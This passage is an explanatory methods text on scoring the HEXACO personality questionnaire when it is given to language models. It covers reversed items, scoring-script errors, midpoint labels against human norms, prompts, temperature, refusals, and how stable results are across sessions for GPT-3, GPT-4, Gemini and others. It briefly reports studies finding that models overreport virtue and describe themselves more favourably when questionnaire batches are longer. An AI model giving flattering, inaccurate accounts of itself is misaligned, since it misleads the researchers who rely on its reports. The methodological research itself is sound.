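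The participants were adolescents, and acquiescence is stronger in children than in adults, so the effect is probably smaller in most HEXACO studies. But the experiment shows that a set of forward-keyed items can have a respectable alpha and still predict poorly.

### What reversed items cost

Adding reversed items often lowers a scale's alpha and can make one trait look like two in a factor analysis. The usual explanation is that respondents overlook a "not", or work out their answer correctly and then tick the wrong end of the scale. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* argues that some of these apparently inconsistent answers are logical. A man of average height can disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short". A statistical model that treats disagreeing with one statement as agreeing with the other would count these accurate answers as inconsistent.

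The same thing can happen with the HEXACO items. A person might care a lot about having money for security but take no pleasure in luxury goods. They would disagree with both greed avoidance items. After recoding, their answer about money would lower their greed avoidance score, and their answer about luxury goods would raise it.

Reverse-keying is also easy to confuse with negation. In Honesty-Humility, all four forward-keyed items contain a "not", "never" or "wouldn't", because agreeing with them means denying some form of dishonesty or greed. Most of the six reversed items are admissions worded affirmatively. A respondent who tends to miss negations will therefore make most of their mistakes on the forward items, although the usual warnings are about reversed ones.

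Researchers disagree about whether to use reversed items. Some recommend avoiding them, while others object only to negations and accept opposites, such as "sad" for "happy". The review favors keeping reversed items, mainly because including them covers more of the trait, but acknowledges that its linguistic explanations still need testing. Dropping them wouldn't stop people from agreeing indiscriminately, and a researcher with only forward-keyed items couldn't detect it. Comparing the two kinds of items can also help show whether a language model is responding to their content at all.

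### How reliable the scores are in people

Ashton and Lee found alphas of .77 to .80 for the six 60-item scales among students and .73 to .80 among adults in Oregon. The full-length scales reached .87 to .91, but only because they have more items. The short form's items were slightly more consistent with each other. Alphas vary more in translations. *Weak associations between personality and contraceptive choice* cites .74 to .83 for the German version and .66 to .80 for the Lithuanian one.

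HEXACO-60 scales are at least as internally consistent when people rate someone else as when they rate themselves. Appalachian State University's *Descriptive Statistics and Internal Consistency Reliabilities of the HEXACO-60 Scales* gives alphas of .80 to .84 for the observer-report form and .76 to .80 for self-reports in a sample of 1,126 students.

Scores on the short form are also stable over time. Henry and colleagues found a median retest correlation of .86 for its six dimensions, almost as high as for the 100-item form. Single items ranged from .39 to .84. The least stable item was about pretending to like someone to get favors, and the item about flattery was also among the bottom five, at .48. Both belong to the sincerity facet, the part of the questionnaire closest to what a safety researcher would want to know about a chatbot. Henry and colleagues suggest that the wording is too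 open. Respondents have to imagine who the "someone" is and how much the favor matters, and they may imagine a different person two weeks later. The item about stealing a million dollars is more specific, and its retest correlation was .79.

Facet scores are less reliable than dimension scores. Appalachian State University's copy of the official key, *Scoring Keys for the 60-Item Version*, describes the facet scales as "very short" and not intended to have high internal consistency. With the same average correlation between items, a shorter scale has a lower alpha. If a facet's items correlate at .30 on average, which Heckman describes as moderately high, alpha is .63 with four items, .56 with three and .46 with two. A two-item facet would need a correlation of .54 between its items to reach an alpha of .70, and items that similar would cover less of the trait.

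Facets with low alphas can still be useful. The key recommends them for predicting closely related outcomes and as indicators of the broader dimensions, and Henry and colleagues found a median retest correlation of .76 for facets on the 60-item form. They think researchers could consider interpreting these scores if further studies show that the scores predict something. Heckman's summary of Lee and Ashton's work adds the precaution of checking whether a single item accounts for a facet's relationship with an outcome. This check is especially important for modesty on the short form, where changing one answer can move the score by up to two points.

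### Errors that automated scoring invites

A researcher testing dozens of models will normally score them with a script. The script may take its key from a different form, since Lee and Ashton's 60-item form isn't simply the first 60 items of the 100-item form and the numbering differs. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* lists the 50 reversed items of the 100-item form. Applying that list to the 60-item form reverses ten items that should stay as they are and misses 13 that need reversing. Honesty-Humility suffers most:

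| Dimension | Wrongly scored items out of 10 | Score for all 5s, correct key | Score for all 5s, wrong list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 7 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Emotionality | 2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Extraversion | 3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Agreeableness | 2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Openness | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The respondent who should have scored 4.3 on Honesty-Humility gets 2.5 with the wrong list of reversed items, even if the script groups the items correctly. Running a row of 5s through the script is a quick test, but it would expose this mistake in only three dimensions. In the other three, the wrong reversals happen to balance out, so matching each item by its text is safer. Human studies have had a similar problem, because Lee and Ashton's website carried an incorrect Norwegian version of the 60-item form until June 2020. Anyone who used that version needs a separate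 key.

Reversing an answer twice leaves it unchanged, because 6 − (6 − 2) is 2. This can easily happen when one program prepares the data and another scores it. Revelle (2024), in *Using R to score personality scales*, explains that the scoring function in a widely used statistics package reverses any item with a minus sign in the key. If the researcher has already reversed those answers, the function restores the original values, and the example score is 2.9 again.

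*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports a related problem in a published comparison of language models with human survey respondents. The human answers to 13 reverse-keyed items were already reversed in the data file, but nobody had reversed the models' answers. Correcting this changed the best model from gpt-5.4-mini, with a score of 0.714, to MiniMax M3, with 0.813.

The rule for recoding reversed items depends on the response scale. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* offered models six options so that they couldn't settle on a middle one. It converted the answers to the usual 1–5 range by computing 1 + (answer − 1) × 4/5, then subtracted the reversed items' scores from 6. Subtracting the unconverted answers from 6 would have turned "strongly agree" into 0, which isn't on the scale, so the correct rule for six options is 7 minus the answer.

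Models also refuse to answer some items, which people taking a paid survey seldom do. Suppose a model with the answers in the worked example refuses the items about stealing and counterfeit money. The other eight recoded answers add up to 33, so their average is 4.1, but a script that still divides by ten gives 3.3. If the script records each refusal as 0 before recoding, both zeros become 6s and the score rises to 4.5, higher than if the model had strongly disagreed with both items. Studies that add up the items instead of averaging them, as *Distracted, hyperactive, and thriving* did with human participants, need the same care with missing answers.

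Dividing by the number of answered items fixes the arithmetic, but the remaining items may no longer represent the whole dimension. In this example, bribery is the only fairness item left. Refusals can also depend on the persona the model is playing. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), one model refused at least once for 107 of 627 personas, and more often for teenagers and very religious characters. Leaving those personas out would change the makeup of the simulated population, so the study reported refusals separately. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also distinguished refusals from answers that its software failed to read. A refusal may reflect the model's training, whereas an unreadable answer may only mean that the model wrote a sentence when the script required a number.

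## Calling a score high or low: the midpoint cut and its alternatives

Many studies replace the score with a word. The simplest rule for doing so is the midpoint cut, which divides the 1 to 5 scale at 3. Scores above 3 are "high" and scores below 3 are "low". A score of exactly 3.0 could go either way, so researchers have to specify what happens to it. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, used the cut on students' Big Five scores and counted 3.0 as low:

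high if score > 3, low if score ≤ 3

Scores of exactly 3.0 are fairly common on a short form. In the human sample of *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), Extraversion on the 60-item form averaged 3.01 with a standard deviation of 0.71. If scores are normally distributed, about one person in 18 would score exactly 3.0, and changing one answer by one step could change that person's label. A model that answered "neutral" to all 60 items would be labelled "low" on all six dimensions.

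A score of 3 means that, after recoding, the respondent agreed with descriptions of the trait as much as they disagreed. They may have chosen "neutral" throughout, or strongly agreed with half the items and strongly disagreed with the rest.

The average score on a scale depends on how its items are worded, since few people agree with an extreme statement and many agree with a mild one. A respondent who scores at the midpoint therefore isn't necessarily average. The median Canadian student scores 2.63 on greed avoidance and 4.00 on social self-esteem (Lee and Ashton, 2018, *Your HEXACO-PI-R Results*). The midpoint cut would classify a student with these typical scores as low in greed avoidance and high in social self-esteem.

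### Where people score

Researchers need a norm group, a sample of people whose scores serve as the comparison, to know what score is average. In *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) used Lee and Ashton's data on the 100-item form from 100,318 visitors to the HEXACO website. Honesty-Humility averaged 3.30 with a standard deviation of 0.74, so the midpoint of 3.00 is 0.41 standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, 66% of people would score above the midpoint.

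The table gives the same calculation for every dimension. The last column is the range within one standard deviation of the mean.

| Dimension | Human mean (SD) | "High" under the midpoint cut | Within one SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 3.30 (0.74) | 66% | 2.56–4.04 |
| Emotionality | 3.12 (0.63) | 58% | 2.49–3.75 |
| Extraversion | 3.22 (0.64) | 63% | 2.58–3.86 |
| Agreeableness | 2.78 (0.63) | 36% | 2.15–3.41 |
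| Conscientiousness | 3.52 (0.55) | 83% | 2.97–4.07 |
| Openness | 3.69 (0.57) | 89% | 3.12–4.26 |

Harbison and Goel's 226 students were just as unevenly divided. The midpoint cut classified 90% of them as high in Openness, 87% in Agreeableness and 84% in Conscientiousness. The study tested whether language models could infer these labels from the students' writing. A program that labeled every student "high" in Openness would have been right 90% of the time. The researchers decided that Openness and Agreeableness were too lopsided to analyze separately.

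### The same score under two rules

Bodroža and colleagues used a different rule. They called a model's score high or low only if it was more than one standard deviation from the human mean, which leaves about 68% of people in the middle. The two rules often disagree about the scores in their paper, which come from older models:

| Model and dimension | Score | Midpoint cut | One-SD rule |
|---|---|---|---|
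| GPT-4o, Honesty-Humility | 4.54 | High | High |
| GPT-3.5, Honesty-Humility | 3.91 | High | Average |
| GPT-4, Openness | 3.28 | High | Average |
| Gemini, Extraversion | 2.91 | Low | Average |
| GPT-4, Emotionality | 2.53 | Low | Average |

GPT-4's Openness is "high" under the midpoint cut even though about three-quarters of people score higher. The rules can also give opposite labels, since an Openness score of 3.05 is high under the cut but low by the human norm.

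The paper gives 42 scores, one for each of seven models on each of the six dimensions. Under the midpoint cut, 39 are high and three are low. Under the one-SD rule, 22 are high, 20 are average and none are low. These counts include every score, although Bodroža and colleagues interpreted only those that were reasonably consistent between two sessions. A reader who saw only the midpoint labels might conclude that Gemini was an introvert, although its score is well within the normal human range.

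The one-SD rule has sharp boundaries too. GPT-4's Emotionality score of 2.53 is only just inside the average range, and it is the mean of two sessions. The standard deviation between the sessions was 1.10, which implies scores of about 1.75 and 3.31, too far apart for any labeling rule to give a stable description of GPT-4. The first score is low under both rules, while the second is high under the midpoint cut and average under the one-SD rule.

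### What a label throws away

Splitting scores into two groups, which statisticians call dichotomization, discards every difference within a group. GPT-3 scored 4.91 on Honesty-Humility and GPT-4 scored 3.85, a gap of 1.4 human standard deviations, but both count as high under the midpoint cut.

The loss is easy to calculate if scores are normally distributed. Suppose that a score has a correlation of *r* with some outcome, such as cheating. After the split, the expected correlation is

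*r* × φ(*z*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of people labeled high, *z* is the distance between the cut and the mean in standard deviations, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For a split at the mean, this is *r* × .399 / .5, or about .80*r*. With small correlations, that costs as much precision as throwing away more than a third of the participants, since .80 squared is .64. Splits far from the mean cost more. For Openness, where the midpoint cut puts 89% of people on one side, the factor is only .61.

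Splitting both variables weakens their correlation more than splitting only one. If researchers split both self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings of Honesty-Humility at their means, the correlation between them would fall from .46 to about .30.

Labels near the cut are also unreliable. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a person's observed score and the average they would get over many testings. It equals the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability), which is 0.29 for a standard deviation of 0.65 and a reliability of .80, both typical of the 60-item form. A person whose long-run average was 3.2 would therefore score 3.0 or lower roughly a quarter of the time. On their results sheet, Lee and Ashton answer the question "Am I really above/below average?" with "Not necessarily", partly because a different set of items would have given a somewhat different score.

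For a model, the relevant error is the variation between repeated runs. In *Cognitive phantoms*, GPT-4 averaged 4.63 on Honesty-Humility with a standard deviation of 0.34, so its "high" label is unlikely to change between runs. It averaged 3.25 on Emotionality with a standard deviation of 0.26, so roughly one run in six would fall below the midpoint of 3 and be labelled "low".

### Percentiles, bands and six-point scales

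A percentile gives the share of the norm group with lower scores, so readers can decide what counts as unusual without a "high" or "low" label. Compared with the website visitors, GPT-3.5 is at about the 80th percentile for Honesty-Humility, and GPT-4 is at about the 17th for Emotionality.

Percentiles are easily confused with percentages of the scale, which count the lowest possible score as 0 and the highest as 100. As percentages, GPT-3.5's 3.91 becomes 73 and GPT-4's 2.53 becomes 38. The midpoint is 50, but the average website visitor scores 57.5 on Honesty-Humility.

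Some researchers add a middle band between low and high. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) uses HEXACO and treats scores of about 4 as high and about 2 as low. With this gap, a small difference in score can't change the label from "low" to "high", but the high threshold is still much harder to reach on some dimensions than on others. About 29% of the website visitors would reach 4 on Openness, but only 3% would on Agreeableness.

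A wrong score range can also skew the bands. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot to imitate one of the paper's authors and gave it a verbal description of his personality based on a Big Five test. Each trait had 24 items scored from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 24 to 120, but the prompt gave the range as 0 to 120. The researchers acknowledge that the bottom of that range is unreachable. If the three bands are equal, "low" ends at 40 and "high" begins at 80, so a person would have to average 1.67 or less per item to be low but only about 3.33 or more to be high.

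Another approach is to remove the neutral option, as *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* does with its six-point scale. After conversion to the 1 to 5 range, the possible answers are 1, 1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 and 5. No single answer can be a 3, but 2.6 and 3.4 average to 3, so a dimension score can still tie with the midpoint.

The conversion also matches only the ends of the two scales. A model that leaned slightly toward honesty on every item would get a converted score of 3.4 with six options, but with five it might choose "neutral" every time and score 3.0. That difference is larger than the distance between the midpoint and the human average for Honesty-Humility, so human norms from the five-point form are only a rough guide to six-point scores.

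### Which norm group suits a model

Human norms vary from sample to sample. GPT-4o's Agreeableness score of 3.69 is at the 93rd percentile among the website visitors, just below the 90th among Lee and Ashton's Canadian students, and at about the 77th in the *Cognitive phantoms* sample. That last sample took the 60-item form, on which Agreeableness scores tend to be slightly higher. Under the one-SD rule, GPT-4o is more agreeable than normal compared with the website visitors, but average compared with the *Cognitive phantoms* sample.

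Publicity also affected the website norm. According to Heckman, a popular science magazine linked to the questionnaire in a June 2014 article about Machiavellianism, and tabloids followed with headlines such as "How Machiavellian Are You?" People who visited afterward scored 0.37 standard deviations lower on Agreeableness and 0.23 lower on Honesty-Humility than earlier visitors. A model will therefore look somewhat kinder and more honest when compared with the later visitors than with the earlier ones.

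A broader sample would reduce the influence of any one group. *The Illusion of Debiasing* uses data from 25,914 people in 16 countries and regions, but it studies how traits vary together and keeps the scores as numbers rather than labelling them high or low. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* argues for matching the norm to the population a model serves. The choice of population can matter a great deal. For example, women and men differ in Emotionality by 0.98 standard deviations in the United States and 0.41 in South Korea.

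A model's score can also be compared with other models' scores, to judge whether it is high or low for a model. Marginal Revolution's *What do the AIs think of us?* (2026) reports that 31 models from seven labs gave almost the same answers to personality tests. When scores are that similar, a small difference can look extreme. GPT-3.5's Agreeableness score of 3.35 was the lowest of the seven models that Bodroža and colleagues tested, 1.7 standard deviations below the models' mean. That is low for a model, but the same score is average for a website visitor and high under the midpoint cut.

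No human group is a natural norm for a model. A person's percentile in a norm group is informative because research, such as the cheating studies, has linked it to behavior. That evidence doesn't extend to a model's percentile. We can accurately write that GPT-4o's answers were more agreeable than those of 93% of website visitors, but writing that GPT-4o is more agreeable than 93% of people assumes that the answers measure the same thing in models and people.

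The right comparison depends on the purpose. A researcher simulating survey respondents needs norms from the population they are simulating. A developer checking whether an update has changed a model's answers doesn't need human norms and can compare the new scores with the previous version's, using the same prompt and questionnaire form.

### When the midpoint cut is defensible

The midpoint cut is reasonable for judging which way a respondent leaned. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, told models to play characters with particular traits, such as introversion, and gave them a Big Five questionnaire. They labeled each trait by whether its total was above or below the midpoint. If a model playing an introvert mostly agrees with descriptions of an extravert, it has failed to follow the instruction, whatever the average human score is.

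The midpoint cut is a weak test even when a model has been told to adopt a trait. A model told to be conscientious passes with a score of 3.1, just above the midpoint of 3, though it might have scored 4 without the instruction. Researchers should also compare the model's scores with and without the instruction.

The cut can also distort measures of consistency. Reusens and colleagues used entropy, which is 0 when every run gets the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly split. Five runs with scores of 2.9, 2.9, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.1 would have an entropy of .97, although the scores barely differ, because they fall on both sides of the midpoint of 3. Five runs ranging from 3.2 to 4.9 would have an entropy of 0 because they are all above it. The researchers chose entropy partly because it doesn't depend on arbitrary thresholds, but the questionnaire labels they calculated it from already depended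 on one.

A researcher can defend calling a HEXACO score high or low relative to the midpoint of 3 if its distance from 3 is large compared with the variation between runs, and if the researcher presents the result as a description of the model's answers. From GPT-3.5's score of 3.91, a researcher can fairly say that the model agreed more than it disagreed with the descriptions of honest and modest people, but about one website visitor in five scored higher, so the score doesn't show that the model is unusually honest.

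## Giving the questionnaire to a model and the scores that result

Giving the questionnaire to a language model takes more setup than handing it to a person. The researcher has to write a prompt (the text that the model replies to), choose the model's settings and turn each reply into a number. Each of these choices can affect the scores, sometimes by more than the difference between an average person and an unusual one.

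### One item at a time or the whole form

The strictest method puts each item in a fresh conversation so that no answer can influence another. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models this way in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) also used this method, sending each item of a survey about motives to four recent Claude models as a single message.

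People remember their earlier answers when they fill in a questionnaire, but a model that is asked each question separately can't see its own. In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) tested how much this matters. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 both HEXACO and a questionnaire about values, and ran the test on the values questionnaire. When they asked about each value separately, GPT-3 rated nearly everything as important. When the prompt also contained the earlier items and GPT-3's answers, its rating for security fell from 5.87 to 2.69 on a six-point scale, and its rating for power fell from 5.34 to 2.92. Related values also began to get similar ratings. They didn't try this with the HEXACO items, so its effect on GPT-3's HEXACO scores is unknown.

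Putting the whole form in one prompt is cheaper and lets the model keep its answers consistent. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) compared the two approaches on a related task, in which a model read life stories and filled in the 60 HEXACO items from them. The scores correlated at .747 with the target profiles when the model answered all 60 items at once, and at .711 when it answered about ten at a time. That difference is small for a pilot with only 50 participants, but the single prompt also cost a sixth as much.

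If a model's earlier answers are in its context, it may match later ones to them, which makes the scale look more reliable whether or not the answers are accurate. A long list of items may also make the personality test easier for the model to detect. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports that models described themselves more favorably when a batch contained more questions.

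The order of the items matters only if earlier items are in the model's context, so a researcher can ignore it when each item is given in a new conversation. If several items are given in the same conversation, the researcher should shuffle them and repeat the test.

### The instruction and the answer options

A chatbot may respond to an item about crying by pointing out that it is an AI. To get around this, Bodroža and colleagues told their models: "Pretend you are a human. Answer the following questions." If that didn't work, they added, "Please, pretend just for the sake of the game."

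Telling a model to pretend it is human gets more answers, but they describe an imagined person. EarthPilot's *If LLMs are all persona, whose persona are they?*, which summarizes a 2026 dataset called Personality Bench, compares personality tests that models took once as themselves and once as a typical human. On a five-point scale, the models rated the typical human 1.69 points higher on Neuroticism than themselves. Bodroža and colleagues didn't ask for a *typical* human, so the effect of their instruction may have been smaller. Still, researchers shouldn't combine scores from "answer as yourself" and "pretend you are a human" as if they measured the same thing.

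The Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek scores in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* are ratings of a hypothetical candidate, not of the models themselves.

The order of the answer options can also affect a model's answers. In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models a Big Five questionnaire with the options in the usual order and then in reverse. They measured agreement between the two sets of answers with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only .401. The statements were the same both times, so the models were responding partly to the position of the options.

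Researchers can give the questionnaire with the answer options in both orders and average the results, which cancels out a steady preference for one position. They should also report the difference between the two orders, because a large one suggests the answers are unreliable. Zheng and colleagues instead asked open-ended questions and had another AI model rate the replies. This removes the position effect, but the rating model can make mistakes.

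### Temperature and the probabilities behind an answer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software running it picks one. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable word. At higher temperatures, it raises each probability to the power of 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and randomly draws a word according to the resulting probabilities.

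Suppose that a model assigns these (invented) probabilities to the five possible answers to an item:

| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .050 | .100 | .150 | .450 | .250 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | .008 | .033 | .075 | .675 | .208 | 4.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |

The same model's average answer to the same item changes by almost 0.3 points, so temperature alone can shift a personality profile.

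If the researcher can see the probabilities, there is no need to draw answers at random. The score for an item can be its expected value, which is each answer multiplied by its probability and added up:

expected value = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

At a temperature of 1, the example gives .05 + .20 + .45 + 1.80 + 1.25, or 3.75. For a reverse-keyed item, the recoded score would be 6 − 3.75, or 2.25. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier study that scored models this way, using a classifier to estimate the probability of each option.

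The expected value preserves information that a single written answer loses. At a temperature of 0, the model writes "4" whether the probability of that answer is .45 or .99. But the expected value doesn't distinguish a model that is certain to answer "neutral" from one that is equally likely to answer 1 or 5, since it is 3 for both. The five probabilities may also add up to less than 1, because the model might write something other than a digit. Rescaling them to add up to 1 then hides how likely the model was to refuse.

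Many companies don't release the probabilities, so researchers have to ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers. In the example, individual answers at a temperature of 1 have a standard deviation of 1.09, so the average of 30 answers would typically be off by about 0.2 points. A ten-item dimension score from a single run would typically be off by about 0.34 points, which is more than the distance from the midpoint to the human average for Honesty-Humility. With 30 answers per item, that error would fall to about 0.06 points.

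Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so the probability of each digit depends on the reasoning in that particular run. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* turned off reasoning for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but Opus 5.5 doesn't allow that. Opus could therefore write up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) before finishing its answer, while the other models had a limit of five. If Opus scores differently, the cause could be the model or the extra reasoning.

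### Refusals and unusable answers

Software usually has to find the rating in a written reply. In the Claude experiment, it looked for a digit and counted a reply without a valid one as missing, which happened only once in each of two runs. Meyer and colleagues restricted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to producing only valid answers. This guarantees complete data, but it also forces models to rate items they would otherwise have refused.

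Leaving refusals as missing is more informative, but even a small share of refusals can rule out many profiles. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Llama-3.1-8B took the 100-item HEXACO form 15 times without a persona and refused 37 of the 1,500 items, or 2.5%. The researchers calculated a dimension score only if the model had answered at least 14 of the 16 items, and dropped the whole profile if any dimension fell short, which excluded five of the 15 profiles.

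An even stricter rule discards a run after one invalid answer. If refusals occurred at random at Llama's rate, this rule would keep only about 8% of runs with a 100-item form. The remaining runs would also be those in which the model was least likely to refuse to describe itself, so their average could be misleading even with no missing answers.

### GPT-3 at eleven temperatures

Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3 the 60-item HEXACO form in 2022, sending each item separately. They collected 100 answers per item at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, and one answer per item at temperature 0. They excluded 1.73% of the answers, mostly because GPT-3 replied in words.

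| Dimension | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 3.80 | 3.74 | 3.72 |
| Emotionality | 3.10 | 3.03 | 3.06 |
| Extraversion | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.58 |
| Agreeableness | 3.10 | 3.16 | 3.28 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.50 | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| Openness | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.68 |

As the temperature rose, Emotionality scores fell and scores on the other dimensions rose, except for Honesty-Humility, which showed no clear change. (The paper's discussion misstates some of these directions, but its table and statistical tests agree.) The effects were statistically significant but small. The largest was a 0.18-point rise in Agreeableness, while scores in the human comparison samples had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 0.7.

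Miotto and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's personality varies with temperature. The simpler explanation is that less probable answers appeared more often at higher temperatures and shifted the average scores. The same thing happened when they asked GPT-3 its age. It answered 33 at a temperature of 0 and 25.6 on average at 1.0, which doesn't mean that raising the temperature changed its age.

"Who is GPT-3?" (Miotto et al., 2022) also suggests that GPT-3 may have a consistent personality at any given temperature, because its scores varied much less than those of human samples. This comparison is misleading because the human figure is the spread between different people, while GPT-3's is the spread between repeated draws from one model. Each GPT-3 score also averages ten separately sampled answers, which reduces random variation by a factor of √10. At a temperature of 1.0, Honesty-Humility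 had a standard deviation of 0.24, which corresponds to about 0.76 for a typical item. GPT-3 often gave different answers to the same question, but averaging removed most of the differences.

### Seven models, five days apart

Bodroža and colleagues tested stability more directly by giving models the 100-item form twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and six other models in June 2024. The table gives the average score from the two sessions, with the agreement between sessions in brackets.

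| | H | E | X | A | C | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 3.30 | 3.12 | 3.22 | 2.78 | 3.52 | 3.69 |
| GPT-3 | 4.91 (.00) | 3.04 (.95) | 3.91 (−.20) | 4.47 (.56) | 4.38 (.38) | 3.85 (.84) |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.91 (.78) | 3.13 (.97) | 3.51 (.78) | 3.35 (.96) | 3.53 (.84) | 3.94 (.57) |
| GPT-4 | 3.85 (.01) | 2.53 (.00) | 3.57 (.00) | 4.07 (.32) | 4.10 (.77) | 3.28 (.00) |
| GPT-4o | 4.54 (.70) | 3.32 (.75) | 3.79 (.55) | 3.69 (.85) | 4.22 (.76) | 4.41 (.48) |
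| Gemini | 4.16 (.04) | 2.72 (.00) | 2.91 (.41) | 4.22 (.25) | 4.29 (.00) | 3.28 (.36) |
| Llama 3 | 4.57 (.87) | 3.44 (.96) | 4.00 (.73) | 4.07 (.93) | 4.07 (.87) | 4.13 (.57) |
| Mixtral | 4.47 (.22) | 3.44 (.52) | 4.72 (.78) | 4.00 (.76) | 4.72 (.00) | 4.88 (.00) |

(The paper prints GPT-3's Extraversion coefficient as .20, but its coefficient for single ratings is −.09, which implies −.20.)

All seven models scored above the human average on Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, although GPT-3.5 was only 0.01 points above it on Conscientiousness.

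The numbers in brackets are intraclass correlations, which measure how closely a model's answers to the 16 items on a scale matched between the two sessions. A value of 1 means the answers were the same both times, and 0 means they agreed no more than the overall variation would produce. These coefficients are for averaged ratings, so they are higher than the coefficients for single ratings. If *r* is the coefficient for a single session, the coefficient for the average of two is 2*r* / (1 + *r*), so Llama 3's .77 for Honesty-Humility becomes .87.

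The researchers interpreted a score only if this coefficient was at least fair (.50 or more) and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Of the 42 HEXACO scores, 19 met both conditions, including only one of GPT-4's and none of Gemini's. By the paper's count, ten of the 19 were above the normal human range and none were below it, so the results are still generally favorable without the unstable scores.

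Some of the zeros are misleading. An intraclass correlation compares disagreement between sessions with variation among items, so it can be near zero even when the sessions agree, if nearly all the answers are the same. Judging by their mean and standard deviation, GPT-3's two Honesty-Humility scores must have been about 5.0 and 4.8. It gave the most honest possible answer to every item in one session and to almost every item in the other, yet its coefficient was 0.00. The paper reports the least agreement on the altruism facet, for much the same reason. GPT-4o's scores on that facet's four items are consistent with its having changed a single answer by one point.

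A score can also be unstable even when the coefficient is high. GPT-3.5's Conscientiousness had a coefficient of .84, but its scores in the two sessions were about 4.0 and 3.1. This can happen if most answers shift in the same direction and the items keep roughly the same ranking. Researchers should therefore publish the scores from both sessions as well as the coefficient.

GPT-4's Honesty-Humility was unstable by either standard. Its coefficient was 0.01, and its two scores, about 4.3 and 3.4, differed by more than one human standard deviation, with the same prompt and no model update in between.

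These coefficients aren't comparable with the human retest correlation of .88 for HEXACO dimensions, which measures whether people keep their rank relative to one another. The coefficients for models measure whether one respondent gives the same pattern of answers across the items of a scale.

Agreement was generally better on the Big Five questionnaire, where GPT-4o's coefficients ranged from .87 to .99, compared with .48 to .85 for the HEXACO dimensions. Bodroža and colleagues suggest that HEXACO items describe specific everyday experiences, such as cleaning an office, which a model has to improvise. The results don't fit that explanation, which implies that the items that apply least to a model should be the least stable. Emotionality, which depends most on having a body and a family, had coefficients of .95 or more in three models, while Conscientiousness, which transfers most easily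 to a chatbot, had coefficients of zero in two.

The differences between models are also hard to explain. The researchers used three platforms and kept their default settings, so the stable models may have been stable only because they ran at lower temperatures.

The scores in the two GPT-3 studies differ far more than temperature could explain. Miotto and colleagues' overall averages were 3.75 for Honesty-Humility and 3.18 for Agreeableness, while Bodroža and colleagues found 4.91 and 4.47. Bodroža and colleagues used a longer form and told the model to pretend to be human. They may also have used a different version of GPT-3. We can't tell how much each difference contributed, so a statement such as "GPT-3 is high in Agreeableness" is incomplete without a description of the test.

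### Shuffling, rephrasing and model size

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues ran a much larger test of stability, called PERSIST, on 25 open-source models and collected more than two million responses. They used a Big Five questionnaire and a test of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, so their results are only indirect evidence about HEXACO. Each model answered the questions in 250 different orders. A separate experiment used 100 rewordings of each question. They set the temperature to 0 for most of the tests, so the variation came mainly from the changes to the prompt.

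Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had standard deviations above 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The paper calls this substantial instability and contrasts it with people's relatively stable views of themselves, but it did not test people with shuffled questions.

The HEXACO retest data give a rough idea of how much people's answers vary. The median retest correlation for single items was .65. If people's answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1 point, this implies that one person's answers typically vary by √(1 − .65), or about 0.6 points, around their own average. The models' 0.3 points is small by comparison. But the people answered about two weeks apart, while the models only saw the same questions in a different order.

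The effects of other changes depended on model size. Rewording the questions made models with at least 50 billion parameters less consistent than shuffling did, but had no clear effect on smaller ones. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the larger models more consistent and the smaller ones much less consistent. The larger group had only four models, so the boundary at 50 billion is tentative. Still, the results suggest that a method that works well for a leading model may give poor results for one that runs on a laptop.

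Reasoning before answering generally made the answers less consistent. Tosato and colleagues found that models wrote different justifications on different runs and ended up with different ratings. In several model families, reasoning also raised the probability the model assigned to each rating it chose. A model might choose "4" after one chain of thought and "2" after another, each with a probability near 1, so a high probability doesn't guarantee that the model will choose the same answer again.

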